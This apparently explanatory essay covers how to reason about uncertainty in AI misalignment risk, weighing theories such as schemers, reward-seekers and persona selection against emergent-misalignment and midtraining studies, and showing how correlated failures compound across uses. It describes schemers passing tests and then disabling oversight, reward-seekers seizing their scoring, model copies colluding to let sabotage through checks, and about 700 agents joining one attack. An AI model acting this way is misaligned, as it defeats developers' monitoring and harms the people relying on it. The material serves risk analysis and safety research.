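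Belrose and Pope also offer evidence directly about schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could get away with something. This is the right sort of argument because it concerns π itself, but they only sketch it. Carlsmith's looser version still holds as a statement of ignorance. If nobody knows π, nobody can justify giving schemers a probability of zero, but nor does the argument support a particular figure such as 25%. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form, in which the conclusion holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. The two sides disagree about whether such a reason exists.

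Belrose and Pope call their own theory goal reductionism. On this view, a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people describe some of these habits as pursuing a goal, but the network has no separate goal that explains its behaviour. Belrose and Pope compare the opposite view with a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. If every small black dot that frogs meet is a fly, evolution cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. They answer that there is no precise fact about the frog's aim, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that do the right thing in the situations they are likely to meet.

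That may be good philosophy of mind, but the two descriptions still predict different things about a frog in a room full of black beads. Belrose and Pope accept that we don't yet know which of a model's habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Their theory therefore makes roughly the same predictions as the kludge family, but emphasizes the patterns in the training data.

### Selecting a character

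*The persona selection model*, from a group at Anthropic, starts from pretraining instead. It argues that a network that learns to predict text must also learn to simulate the people and characters who produce it, including fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, we can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what that character would do.

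The model describes post-training as evidence about the character. In symbols,

P(c | training) ∝ P(c) × Π P(yₖ | xₖ, c),

where c is a possible character, P(c) is how plausible pretraining made it, and the product runs over training examples in which the Assistant gave response yₖ to request xₖ. Characters who would probably have given those responses gain weight. A spread of characters remains at the end, and the conversation itself can shift it further, so the Assistant need not be the same in every context.

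This explains some odd results. A model trained to use out-of-date names for birds can answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States has 38 states, because a person who uses those names probably lived then. It also explains why the framing of an example matters. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other ways, but not if the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, because complying with such a request isn't a sign of malice.

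The Anthropic group doesn't know how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. At the other, the network is an alien agent that only acts the part (proponents of this view draw it as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a mask). Between these, the network might contain a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged might learn to change personality whenever the user seemed bored. The switching would serve the aim of engagement even if none of the characters had that aim. The group expects that heavier post-training will give aims outside any character more opportunity to develop, so a theory that works for today's chatbots may work less well for systems trained mostly by reinforcement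 learning.

### Agreement in training and disagreement afterwards

The table shows what pure versions of these theories predict the code-writing program will do. The tests are ordinary safety tests, which resemble training or appear to affect whether the developer will release the program. In the untested situation, the program controls a company's servers and nobody is watching.

| What training produced | In training | In ordinary tests | Unsupervised control of servers |
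|---|---|---|---|
| Kludge | High scores | Behaves well | Repeats habits from training, with no coherent plan |
| Reward-seeker | High scores | Behaves well | Takes over its own scoring if it can, otherwise works as if someone were grading it |
| Influence-seeker | High scores | Behaves well | Hides faults that might lead the company to replace it |
| Schemer | High scores | Behaves well | Disables oversight and tries to shape later models |
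| Well-meaning Assistant character | High scores | Behaves well | Acts as a conscientious person would |
| Alien agent playing the Assistant | High scores | Behaves well | Unknown, since its aims could be anything |

Real systems are unlikely to fit one type exactly, and Redwood expects the boundaries between types to be blurred. The reward-seeker's entry is also less certain than it looks, because there may be no reward to seek after release, and it is unclear what such a system would then do. Redwood's best guess is that it would act as though it might still be in training.

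A developer who sees only the middle two columns can't tell the rows apart, no matter how many models they train or responses they sample.

### Three layers of ignorance

Someone who was sure of one theory would still not know its parameters. For a reward-seeker, an important parameter is the length of what the system treats as one episode. A system that treats each coding task as an episode has little time to gain anything by seizing the servers. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover could be the surest way to a high reward. Redwood Research regards this length as a key question in judging how dangerous such systems are, and nobody has measured it for a frontier model.

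The next layer of uncertainty is about which theory of learned goals is true. An analyst can handle it as seismologists handle competing models in a logic tree, by giving each theory a weight.

The last layer is the possibility that every theory on the list is wrong, which Marzocchi and Jordan call ontological error. Assigning weights to rival theories hides this possibility. Marzocchi and colleagues note that a weighted average, such as the mean hazard in seismology, treats the rivals as mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that exactly one is true. No seismologist believes that about the branches of a logic tree, so some reinterpret each weight as the probability that a branch "should be used". Marzocchi and colleagues prefer to treat the models as a sample of scientific opinion and infer the wider distribution from which it came.

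Theories of learned goals are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. A system could be a reward-seeker in some situations and a well-meaning character in others, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* attributes much of the danger to systems that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise harmless. Most of the theories concern the motives that training instils, but the same post warns that motives could change after release. For example, one copy of a system, given a very ambitious task, might adopt an ambitious goal of its own and pass it to other copies through shared notes or memory. An analyst who considers only motives from training assigns no probability to such a change.

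The remedy that Marzocchi and colleagues propose is also harder to apply here because it needs an unbiased sample of models. The theories in the table come from a small community whose members read and respond to one another's work. If the theories share a mistaken assumption, the spread of their predictions will be too narrow.

The variation in predictions under one theory doesn't show whether that theory is wrong. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues make a related argument about weather, climate and financial forecasting, where modellers run one model many times from slightly different starting points. Doing so accounts for uncertainty about the starting point but not for errors in the model's structure. In a non-linear model, even a slight structural error can make the resulting probabilities seriously misleading.

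### Bayes' rule for theories

When evidence D arrives, Bayes' rule replaces the weight wᵢ on each theory Tᵢ with a new one:

wᵢ′ = wᵢ P(D | Tᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ P(D | Tⱼ).

P(D | Tᵢ) is the probability of the evidence if theory i is true. If this probability is the same, p, for every theory, the numerator is wᵢp and the denominator is p times the sum of the weights, which is 1. The p cancels, so wᵢ′ = wᵢ, regardless of the size of the test or whether p is 0.5 or 0.99. A million clean results that every theory predicted equally well would not change the weights, though they would establish how the system behaves under the test conditions.

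A theory with an unknown parameter θ predicts an average over its possible values,

P(D | Tᵢ) = ∫ P(D | θ, Tᵢ) fᵢ(θ) dθ,

where fᵢ is the distribution of belief about θ if the theory is true. A clean record therefore counts against a theory if the system would misbehave in the tests at some of the plausible values. If half of our belief about schemers is in ones too clumsy to hide, a clean record should lower the weight on schemers, and most of what remains will be on the competent ones.

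Bayes' rule alone cannot detect ontological error. "None of the above" gives no probability to any result, so it can't be used in the formula. The rule also divides by the total probability of the result, so the weights still add up to 1 even when every theory gave that result a very low probability. The theory that gave it the highest probability gains weight and may look like a success. An analyst also has to look at the denominator, because a tiny value is a sign that something is missing from the list. Marzocchi and Jordan recommend checking observations against the forecast made before the data came in, instead of one fitted to the data, because this is the more severe test.

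An experiment shifts the probabilities assigned to the theories if they predict different results. In what Redwood calls an honest test, the developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own weights and training process, inside an isolated container, and watch what it does. A pure reward-seeker would set its reward to the maximum, because it doesn't care what the developers do about it later. An influence-seeker or a schemer would decline, to avoid losing its chance of release. A well-meaning character would decline too, so the test can separate reward-seekers from the rest but not schemers from well-meaning characters. It works only if the system believes the offer.

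Other experiments can help distinguish between other pairs of theories. Developers can ask one copy of a system to check another copy's work for sabotage. A reward-seeker would probably report the other copy, since it gains nothing by staying quiet, but two schemers with the same long-term goal would have a reason to cooperate. Developers can also keep their most careful grading method out of training and use it only to evaluate the finished model. A system that does well on the ordinary grading and badly on the careful grading has learned to score well on the ordinary grading, but this doesn't show whether it does so out of habit, to get reward or as part of a long-term plan.

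Developers can easily make such tests uninformative by training on them. Suppose a model fails an honest test and its developers train it until it passes. If the model was a reward-seeker, it may have learned not to believe the offer, or training may have replaced it with an influence-seeker that cares about being released. Every theory then predicts a pass, so another pass would not help show which theory is true. Redwood observes that developers in a race may have to choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training against the warning signs, and losing the race.

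The probabilities P(D | Tᵢ) are also hard to write down honestly once the result is known. In the comments on *the persona selection model*, a critic complained that the theory could have explained the opposite of many of its successes, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. The dispute centred on a 2025 finding that surprised most researchers.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident when they fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant answering simple coding requests with insecure code. The models went on to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Zhang and colleagues studied the effect using reckless financial advice, and others have since produced it with bad medical advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

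*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. The survey is the closest the field has come to publicly testing its theories against an unseen outcome. This is only one case, but it suggests that forecasters in 2025 should have given substantial weight to the chance that all the existing theories were wrong. Behavior in the untested regime is even harder to forecast, because it involves more capable systems in less familiar conditions.

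The persona selection model can now explain why the models became harmful. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, so the training examples raise the weight on malicious characters. The critic replied that the theory could have explained harmless models just as well, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm and is therefore weak evidence of malice. One of the post's authors answered that the training examples look deliberate, because the assistant inserts a weakness that nobody asked for and for no apparent reason. The critic disagreed about how unusual the examples were. The critic admitted, however, that the theory could less easily have explained the opposite of the bird-name result, since hardly anyone alive today uses those names.

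Both are partly right. The author has a good argument that harmful behaviour was more probable under the persona theory than under most rivals, and says that the result persuaded some people who had doubted the theory. But nobody wrote down the probability under the persona theory beforehand, and the argument over the examples shows how much freedom there was to choose it afterwards.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to replace such explanations with a measurement taken before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training examples and on 822 other prompts, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They then measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, another language model rated how evil the answer to each prompt was.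 The farther a prompt was from the training examples, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 neighbouring prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. The ratings also correlated at only 0.60 with human ones. A forecast for a single prompt would be much less accurate. Still, the distance can be measured in advance, so the theory's predictions can be publicly tested and shown to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict differences in alignment between questions afterwards.

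Li and colleagues then used their measurements to argue against the persona theory. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, how evil its answers were had no relation to distance. They also examined the "misalignment direction", a pattern of activations that earlier work had found to be similar in models misaligned by different data. In one model family, the directions from medical and financial advice were alike (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

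This is strong evidence against a simple switch to one evil character, but weaker evidence against the Anthropic group's stated theory, which allows the character to vary with context. A defender could say that insecure code makes the Assistant malicious in contexts that resemble coding, but each allowance like this spreads the theory's predictions over more outcomes and so lowers the probability it gave to the one that occurred.

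Other work casts doubt on how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it and at first found that a few good examples removed it almost at once. Most of this effect turned out to come from a difference in response length between the two data sets. With the lengths matched, the models switched back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours changed, and that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one behaviour. The evidence D in Bayes' rule is therefore uncertain, and a theory should not gain much weight for explaining a number that depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions.

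Soligo and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on which solutions are easier to learn. A network can learn to give bad advice only on the subject of its examples, but they found that the general solution, bad behaviour everywhere, was more stable and more efficient. They measured something like π in the counting argument, for a case where both solutions fit the training data. The case does not involve schemers, but it shows how researchers could replace a count with evidence about which solutions training tends to produce.

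### The midtraining study

If pretraining supplies the characters that models play, then stories about AI systems should affect how AI systems behave. Much of the internet's writing about AI describes machines that deceive people or escape control, and some researchers worry that models learn to behave the same way. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training models on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made them choose misaligned actions more often, and that documents about aligned AI had the opposite effect.

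OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the idea on a larger model and under more realistic conditions. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They midtrained one on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which a fictional AI faces a temptation and acts well, and another on the same quantity of documents in which the AI acts badly. The third version skipped midtraining.

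All three models then went through the same post-training, a mixture of supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not mask the effect of the documents. After post-training, the models were about equally capable, and the researchers compared them on three sets of tests, each less like the documents than the last.

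| Tests | What they involve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action in fictional scenarios like those in the documents | Good-AI documents best, no documents next, bad-AI documents worst |
| Conversations | Seven evaluations, including deception, blackmail and removing safety checks | Good and bad documents similar on five of seven, and both at least as good as no documents |
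| Tasks with actions | Secretly breaking rules, and cheating on impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

The multiple-choice result agrees with that of Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller and all three models scored higher. The conversation results were mixed. Good-AI documents produced better behaviour than bad-AI documents in the blackmail scenario, but worse behaviour in a test of concern for human well-being. In the tasks with actions, the model trained on good-AI documents did best on two evaluations and worst on another. Alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning in every conversation test except blackmail, and this training mattered more than the documents did.

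The researchers had no good explanation for why stories of misbehaviour sometimes improved behaviour. They suggested that any documents about alignment may make the subject more salient, so that the model learns good conduct from reinforcement learning more quickly. Some of the reversals may also be due to chance, because there was only one run for each kind of document and runs of the same recipe can differ noticeably. For the same reason, the study can't rule out a modest effect of the documents on realistic tasks.

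The results are evidence against any theory in which the stories a model has read largely determine its conduct, since that theory predicted the same order in all three sets of tests. They are weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which does not specify how much a document influences a model relative to an episode of reinforcement learning. One of its authors had conceded in the comments that some of the behavioural evidence depends on that balance. The study gives a rough idea of the balance for one model, one set of documents and one point in training. OpenAI notes that more documents, different ones or earlier training on them might have worked better.

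It doesn't favour any row of the earlier table, because none of them gave a clear prediction for these tests. OpenAI also says the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved. Both sets of documents describe AI systems in situations where researchers are watching for misconduct. If better test recognition is why the two midtrained models outscored the third in conversation, their higher scores wouldn't show how they behave when they have no reason to suspect a test.

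## Combining the three sources in one calculation

The probability that an AI system does something harmful at least once while people use it depends on which responses are sampled, which model the training run produced and which theory of learned goals is true. Reducing all three to a single probability of failure per use and compounding it over the number of uses is valid only when the failures are independent, and failures of AI systems often are not.

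### SketchyBot

The contributor who started an online forum exchange about an imaginary AI system called SketchyBot had previously argued that if running one copy for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, then running it for five years has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The contributor withdrew this argument because it treats each month as an independent 5% chance, when the 5% might instead express uncertainty about what the world is like. For example, there might be a 95% probability that SketchyBot is completely safe and a 5% probability that it destroys the world on its first day. Then the total risk is 5% whether one copy runs for five years or 60 copies run at once, and if the world survives the first day, SketchyBot is safe.

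Someone could also be unsure which of these descriptions is right. The last row of the table gives each a probability of one half.

| What the 5% means | Risk in the first month | Risk over five years | Risk in month 61, after 60 safe months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chance every month | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Doubt about which world we live in | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Even odds between the two | 5% | 50% | 0.2% |

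The first month's risk is the same in every row, so reporting only that risk leaves out most of what matters over five years. Under even odds, 60 safe months cut the probability that the risk is fresh each month from 50% to under 5%. The contributor counted survival as some evidence of safety, but not strong evidence, because an advanced system might behave well until it was able to do harm.

Commenters showed that the contributor's conclusion, that only aleatory uncertainty compounds, isn't quite right, because some aleatory uncertainty doesn't compound. Suppose that SketchyBot has a 5% chance of acquiring harmful values during training, and that its values never change afterwards. This uncertainty is aleatory, but the draw happens only once, so the risk stays at 5% however long the system runs. A commenter who kept computer systems running for a living described an intermediate case, in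 which new hardware and software fail mostly when first switched on. If SketchyBot's risk were 5% in its first month and 0.01% in each later month, its five-year risk would be 5.6%.

Another commenter gave a case in which risk from ignorance does compound across questions. Suppose an AI system with perfect values still fails on 1% of all possible questions. Chance plays no part in whether it fails on a given question, but nobody knows which questions it fails on. A set of 300 unrelated questions therefore has a 95% probability of including at least one failure. Asking a single question 300 times leaves the risk at 1%.

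Risk compounds in this way when the uses are independent, meaning that one use's failure gives no information about whether another will fail. Uses are usually independent when the uncertainty comes from chance events that occur anew in each use, and usually not when it comes from doubt about the world, but the analyst has to check each case.

The contributor accepted this, but still gave a lot of weight to a roughly constant risk per second of running an advanced system, because at any moment it might escape its container or have a dangerous insight. A commenter suggested estimating the chance that the system ever becomes dangerous, since people have better intuitions about that than about a risk per second. The contributor wanted to keep the rate, because many systems might become dangerous eventually but not soon, and people could run them for limited periods or use the delay to prepare.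 A rate gives more information than a total, but an analyst who uses one must at some point convert it into a total, and will get that step wrong if part of the rate reflects doubt rather than chance.

### Averaging last

As with repeated earthquakes, the rule is to work out the chance of a failure for each possible rate, and only then to average over belief about the rate. With q as the chance of failure per use and F as the belief about it, the volcano formula gives

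P(at least one failure in n uses) = ∫ [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] dF(q).

The bracket assumes that the uses are independent once q is fixed, so all the dependence between them comes from sharing one unknown q.

If every bias q of the bent coin is equally likely, the chance of at least one head in ten tosses is 1 − ∫(1 − q)¹⁰ dq = 10/11, or 91%. Averaging over the biases first gives a 50% chance of heads per toss, and therefore a 99.9% chance of at least one head in ten, which is correct for a fair coin but too high for the bent one.

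Compounding the average failure rate, q̄, over n uses can overstate the chance of at least one failure but never understate it. This is because (1 − q)ⁿ is a convex function of q (its graph curves upward), and the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. The true chance lies between q̄ and 1 − (1 − q̄)ⁿ. It equals the upper limit when the analyst knows q exactly, and the lower limit when q must be either 0 or 1, meaning that either every use fails or none does.

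A useful measure of how strongly failures go together is the correlation between any two uses,

ρ = Var(q) / [q̄(1 − q̄)].

For SketchyBot, counting each month as one use, ρ is 0 if the risk is independent each month, 1 if it comes entirely from doubt about the world, and 0.5 if these two possibilities are equally likely. Two analysts can therefore agree on q̄ but disagree completely about ρ, and asking them only for the chance of failure next month would not reveal the disagreement.

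### The order of the random draws

With several sources of uncertainty, the integral soon becomes hard to calculate, and it is easier to simulate the system's entire deployment many times. Each simulation follows the same steps.

1. Draw a theory of learned goals, with probabilities equal to the weights.
2. Draw a value for anything the theory leaves open, such as how long a stretch of work a reward-seeker treats as one episode.
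3. Draw a training run from those that the theory says the recipe could produce. This fixes how the model behaves in every situation.
4. Draw the n situations that the model will meet in use.
5. Draw a response to each situation, and note whether it is a failure.
6. Record whether the history contains at least one failure, then go back to step 1.

The share of histories with a failure estimates the overall probability of failure. If the computer also records which theory each history used, the analyst can report the probability under each theory, much as seismologists keep a hazard curve for each branch of a logic tree.

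The most important choice is how often the computer repeats each draw. It draws a theory once per simulated history, because the same theory is true throughout. It draws one training run if the developer trains one model, and a new run each time the developer retrains. It usually draws a new situation and a new response for every use. But if a customer gives the system the same task every day, the computer should draw that situation once and repeat only the response.

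### Three theories and ten critical tasks

Suppose a developer is about to train a system for critical tasks, which nobody can safely try out beforehand and in which a failure would do serious harm. The developer takes three theories seriously. The numbers below are invented, and a real analyst would find them very hard to justify.

- Theory A has a weight of 0.6. Every run produces a model that fails once in a million tasks.
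- Theory B has a weight of 0.3. One run in five produces a model that fails on 1% of tasks, and the other runs are as good as those under A.
- Theory C has a weight of 0.1. Every run produces a model that passes all tests and fails every critical task, as a competent schemer might.

Under A, the chance of at least one failure in ten critical tasks is about 0.00001. Under B it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) + 0.8 × 0.00001, or about 0.019, and under C it is 1. The weighted average is

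0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.019 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.106,

or about 11%.

Averaging the theories' predictions for a single task gives 0.6 × 0.000001 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1, or about 10.1%. Compounding this average over ten tasks gives 1 − 0.899¹⁰, or 65%, which is six times too high. The table compares the two methods as the number of tasks grows.

| Critical tasks | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Weighted average | Compounding the one-task average |
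|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 100% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.9% | 100% | 10.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 12.7% | 100% | 13.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 100% | 16.1% | over 99.9% |

Over ten tasks, C contributes 95% of the total risk. Over 1,000 tasks, C's contribution falls to 62% and B's rises to 37%, because the effects of a bad run have had time to appear. The risk from B alone levels off near 20%, the share of runs that are bad.

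A simulation gives the same answers only if it makes its draws in the right order. If it drew a new theory before every task, it would return the 65%. If it kept the theory but drew a new run before every task, the error would be too small to notice over ten tasks, but over 1,000 tasks it would raise its estimates of B's risk from 20% to 87% and of the total from 16% to 36%.

Simple simulation also measures very small risks poorly. With 10,000 histories, the estimate of 10.6% would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But only about 6,000 histories would use theory A, under which a history of ten tasks has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a failure, so the simulation would almost certainly show no failures under A. An analyst who needs the risk under A can calculate it from the formula, or simulate each theory separately with enough histories and then apply the weights.

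The answer for ten tasks is slightly higher than the weight on C, so it is no more accurate than that weight. If the developer will commit only to a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, and keeps A twice as likely as B, the result lies between 5.6% and 20.5%, and more computation won't narrow that range.

Before training, the developer has three possible values for the ten-task risk, 0.001%, 1.9% and 100%. After training, the difference between good and bad runs under B is epistemic, so B splits into a good branch with weight 0.24 and risk 0.001%, and a bad branch with weight 0.06 and risk 9.6%. The weighted average is still 10.6%, but the 80th fractile has dropped from 1.9% to 0.001%. The National Academies panel raised the same objection to fractiles, but about faults instead of training runs.

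### A thousand clean tests

Now suppose the developer trains the model and gives it 1,000 ordinary tests, and it passes them all. The probability of this result is 0.999 under A, 0.799 under B and 1 under C. Bayes' rule then gives the theories' new weights.

| | Weight before testing | Weight after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.600 | 0.638 |
| Theory B, good run | 0.240 | 0.255 |
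| Theory B, bad run | 0.060 | 0.000003 |
| Theory C | 0.100 | 0.106 |

The tests made a bad run much less likely, because a bad run would have failed about ten of them. They don't distinguish A from C. The probability that bad runs lost was spread proportionally over the other possibilities, so C is now slightly more likely than before.

As a result, the chance of at least one failure in ten critical tasks rises from 10.57% to 10.65%, while the chance in 1,000 critical tasks falls from 16.1% to 10.7%. The break-even point is between 11 and 12 tasks. Over fewer tasks, bad runs added little risk, and ruling them out slightly raises the probability of the theory under which the system is dangerous from the first task.

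After a million clean tests the weight on C would be 0.24, and after ten million it would be over 0.999. This apparent evidence of scheming comes from giving A a failure rate of exactly one in a million, at which ten million clean tests are very improbable. A sensible analyst would allow A a range of rates, some of them much lower, and A would then explain the record well enough. The mistake is to treat an invented parameter as known, which is easy to do in a calculation with many branches, where nobody looks at the parameters one at a time.

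The calculation also assumes that a system of type C never fails a test, so a single failure would rule C out, though a real schemer could blunder. Suppose instead that the developer builds tests realistic enough that a system of type C has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a real critical task and failing it. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that such a system passes all 100 of 100 tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and doing so would cut the weight on C from 10% to 0.07%.

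But the slips may not be independent. Perhaps tests of this design fool one type C system in 20 every time and never fool the other 19. Each test still has a 5% chance of catching a type C system, but 100 clean tests would leave the weight on type C at 9.9%. Test results, like failures in use, can share a common cause, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many different ways the tests could catch the system. A hundred variations on one artificial office provide little more evidence than a single test.

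### Failures that come together

Dependence between uses makes at least one failure less likely but makes it more likely that every use fails. The probability that all n uses fail is the average of qⁿ over belief about q, which is never less than q̄ⁿ. In the three-theory case, the probability that all ten critical tasks fail is 10%, because C makes every one of them fail. Raising the one-task average to the tenth power gives about one in ten billion.

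Both methods give an expected 1.006 failures in ten tasks. If failures were independent, the most likely outcomes would be one failure or none, and a company could perhaps plan for an occasional repair. Under the three theories, the number of failures is nearly always zero or ten.

The same arithmetic applies to layers of protection. Suppose a company has one copy of a model do the work, a second check it and a third check the checker, and each has a 10% chance of letting a particular kind of sabotage through. If their failures were independent, the sabotage would succeed once in 1,000 attempts. If all three always failed together for one reason, such as a shared long-term goal, it would succeed once in ten. Redwood Research expects two schemers with the same goal to cooperate, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously when the layers share weights.

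When agents can communicate, a shared q is no longer the only source of dependence between them, so the draw in step 5 of the simulation also has to depend on what other copies have already done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on one unsanctioned message board joined a single attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Independent failures would practically never produce that result.

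In a simple model of contagion, each misbehaving copy draws in r others on average. If r is below 1, one defection leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) misbehaving copies in all, which is two at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. If r is above 1, a single defection can spread through a large share of the copies in contact. Testing one copy on its own gives no information about r.

### How AI risk assessments treat the two kinds

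Engineers combine chances of this sort using a standard method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate how likely each event is, often from the failure records of parts, and combine the estimates. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core.

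*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual inputs are missing for general-purpose AI. A power grid consists of generators, transformers and breakers, and an analyst can combine their failure rates according to how they are connected. Nobody can yet break a neural network down into components like these. Its decision procedure is also opaque and changes with fine-tuning and new releases, and a capable system might fail in ways its assessors did not foresee. A fixed average time between failures therefore makes little sense for such a system.

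The framework asks assessors to place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, such as an order of magnitude, and to document their evidence and assumptions. Bands are reasonable when assessors know little, and they avoid the false precision of a figure with two decimal places. But a band for a single use doesn't show how the risk grows with repeated use. SketchyBot's 5% a month falls in the 1% to 10% band whether it is a fresh chance each month or uncertainty about a fixed fact, but the five-year risk is 95% in the first case and 5% in the second. In the three-theory case, the theories' estimates of the risk of a single task range from one in a million to certainty. A band covering all three would span six orders of magnitude, while a narrower band around the 10% average would contain none of them.

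Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic. They attribute it to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to model weights, and developers' practice of fitting a system's internal structure to data instead of designing it. They expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI systems this way, because a system's behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The invented case fits this view for critical tasks, where most of the risk came from not knowing which theory is true. For behaviour that a developer can test, repeated sampling and repeated training suggest that a good deal of the uncertainty is due to chance.

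Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. Many also measure only a model's capabilities, which are an input to a risk estimate, not an estimate of harm. Touzet and colleagues recommend several established tools, including Monte Carlo simulation (the nested simulation above is an example), Bayesian networks and copulas. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events feeding into it, so a common cause such as "this model is a schemer" appears once and affects every event that follows from it. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions with a chosen kind and strength of dependence, which helps when an analyst believes that events tend to occur together but can't name the cause.

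These tools all need numbers for the dependence, and for AI systems those numbers are mostly guesses. We have almost no data on how likely one copy of a model is to fail at a critical task after another copy has failed at the previous one. To use the tools, though, the analyst has to write a guess down. Just multiplying the probabilities assumes that the correlation is zero, which is also a guess and often the worst one available.

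Some researchers doubt that ignorance should be expressed as a probability at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that experts asked about an AI catastrophe usually give a best-guess probability, known as p(doom), because there is little empirical evidence. He argues that policymakers and analysts need not ask only for probabilities, and he promotes other tools for handling the uncertainty. A single p(doom) has the same defect as SketchyBot's 5%, because it mixes doubt about which theory is true with chance under each theory, and readers can't separate the two from the figure alone.

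Interval probabilities are one alternative. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend ordinary statistics for aleatory (or "stochastic") uncertainty and use intervals to illustrate how an assessor can express epistemic uncertainty. An evaluator might say that a model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of giving inaccurate information, instead of saying 40%. The evaluator can explain this range with coin tosses, since the chance is at least that of two heads in two tosses and at most that of one head in one toss.

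If the probability that one answer is inaccurate is given as an interval of 25% to 50%, the interval shows how unsure the evaluator is about that answer, but not how likely errors are over many answers. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one inaccurate answer in ten is between 94% and 99.9%. If the model either knows the subject and gets all ten right, or doesn't and gets all ten wrong, the probability stays between 25% and 50%. The evaluator has to state separately which case applies.

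Wilson and colleagues use hiring software to show why variability matters even when the average looks fine. A common legal rule of thumb treats a selection process as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In their illustration, two tools both have an expected ratio of 85%, but the one with more variable results is over 60% more likely to fall below 80%. They also class the choice of 80% as epistemic uncertainty, because no evidence shows that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. That label is doubtful, since the choice depends at least partly on values and more data about hiring might never settle it.

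A review of research on hiring tools suggests that assessors often omit even the easier kind of uncertainty. Of 21 common measures of fairness in hiring, only one could quantify probabilistic uncertainty, and 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. Hiring has plenty of data and clear outcomes, so the difficulty of the subject can't explain the omission.

Alignment research is better at admitting uncertainty than at measuring it. In a pilot for a larger study, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers in the field. Nine included a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. In a separate audit of eight papers, scores for structured accounting of uncertainty, such as listing unknowns and estimating the remaining risk, were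 close to zero. The pilot is small, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing independent verification runs from 0 to 28%, so the practice might be less rare than the pilot suggests, but it is unlikely to be common.

Navaie also cites aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and warns against copying the number. Aircraft engineers have records of how often parts fail, well-defined failure modes and stable operating conditions. Alignment researchers have none of these, so they would have nothing to compare such a precise target with.

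## Whether the split should change a decision

The split between chance and ignorance can affect a decision, such as whether to build a plant or release an AI system, when waiting would bring information and a mistake would be hard to undo. The view that the split is no use in choosing how to act on a probability of failure is right when nobody can learn anything before the outcome, because a sensible person would then make the same choice either way.

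### The coin before and after the toss

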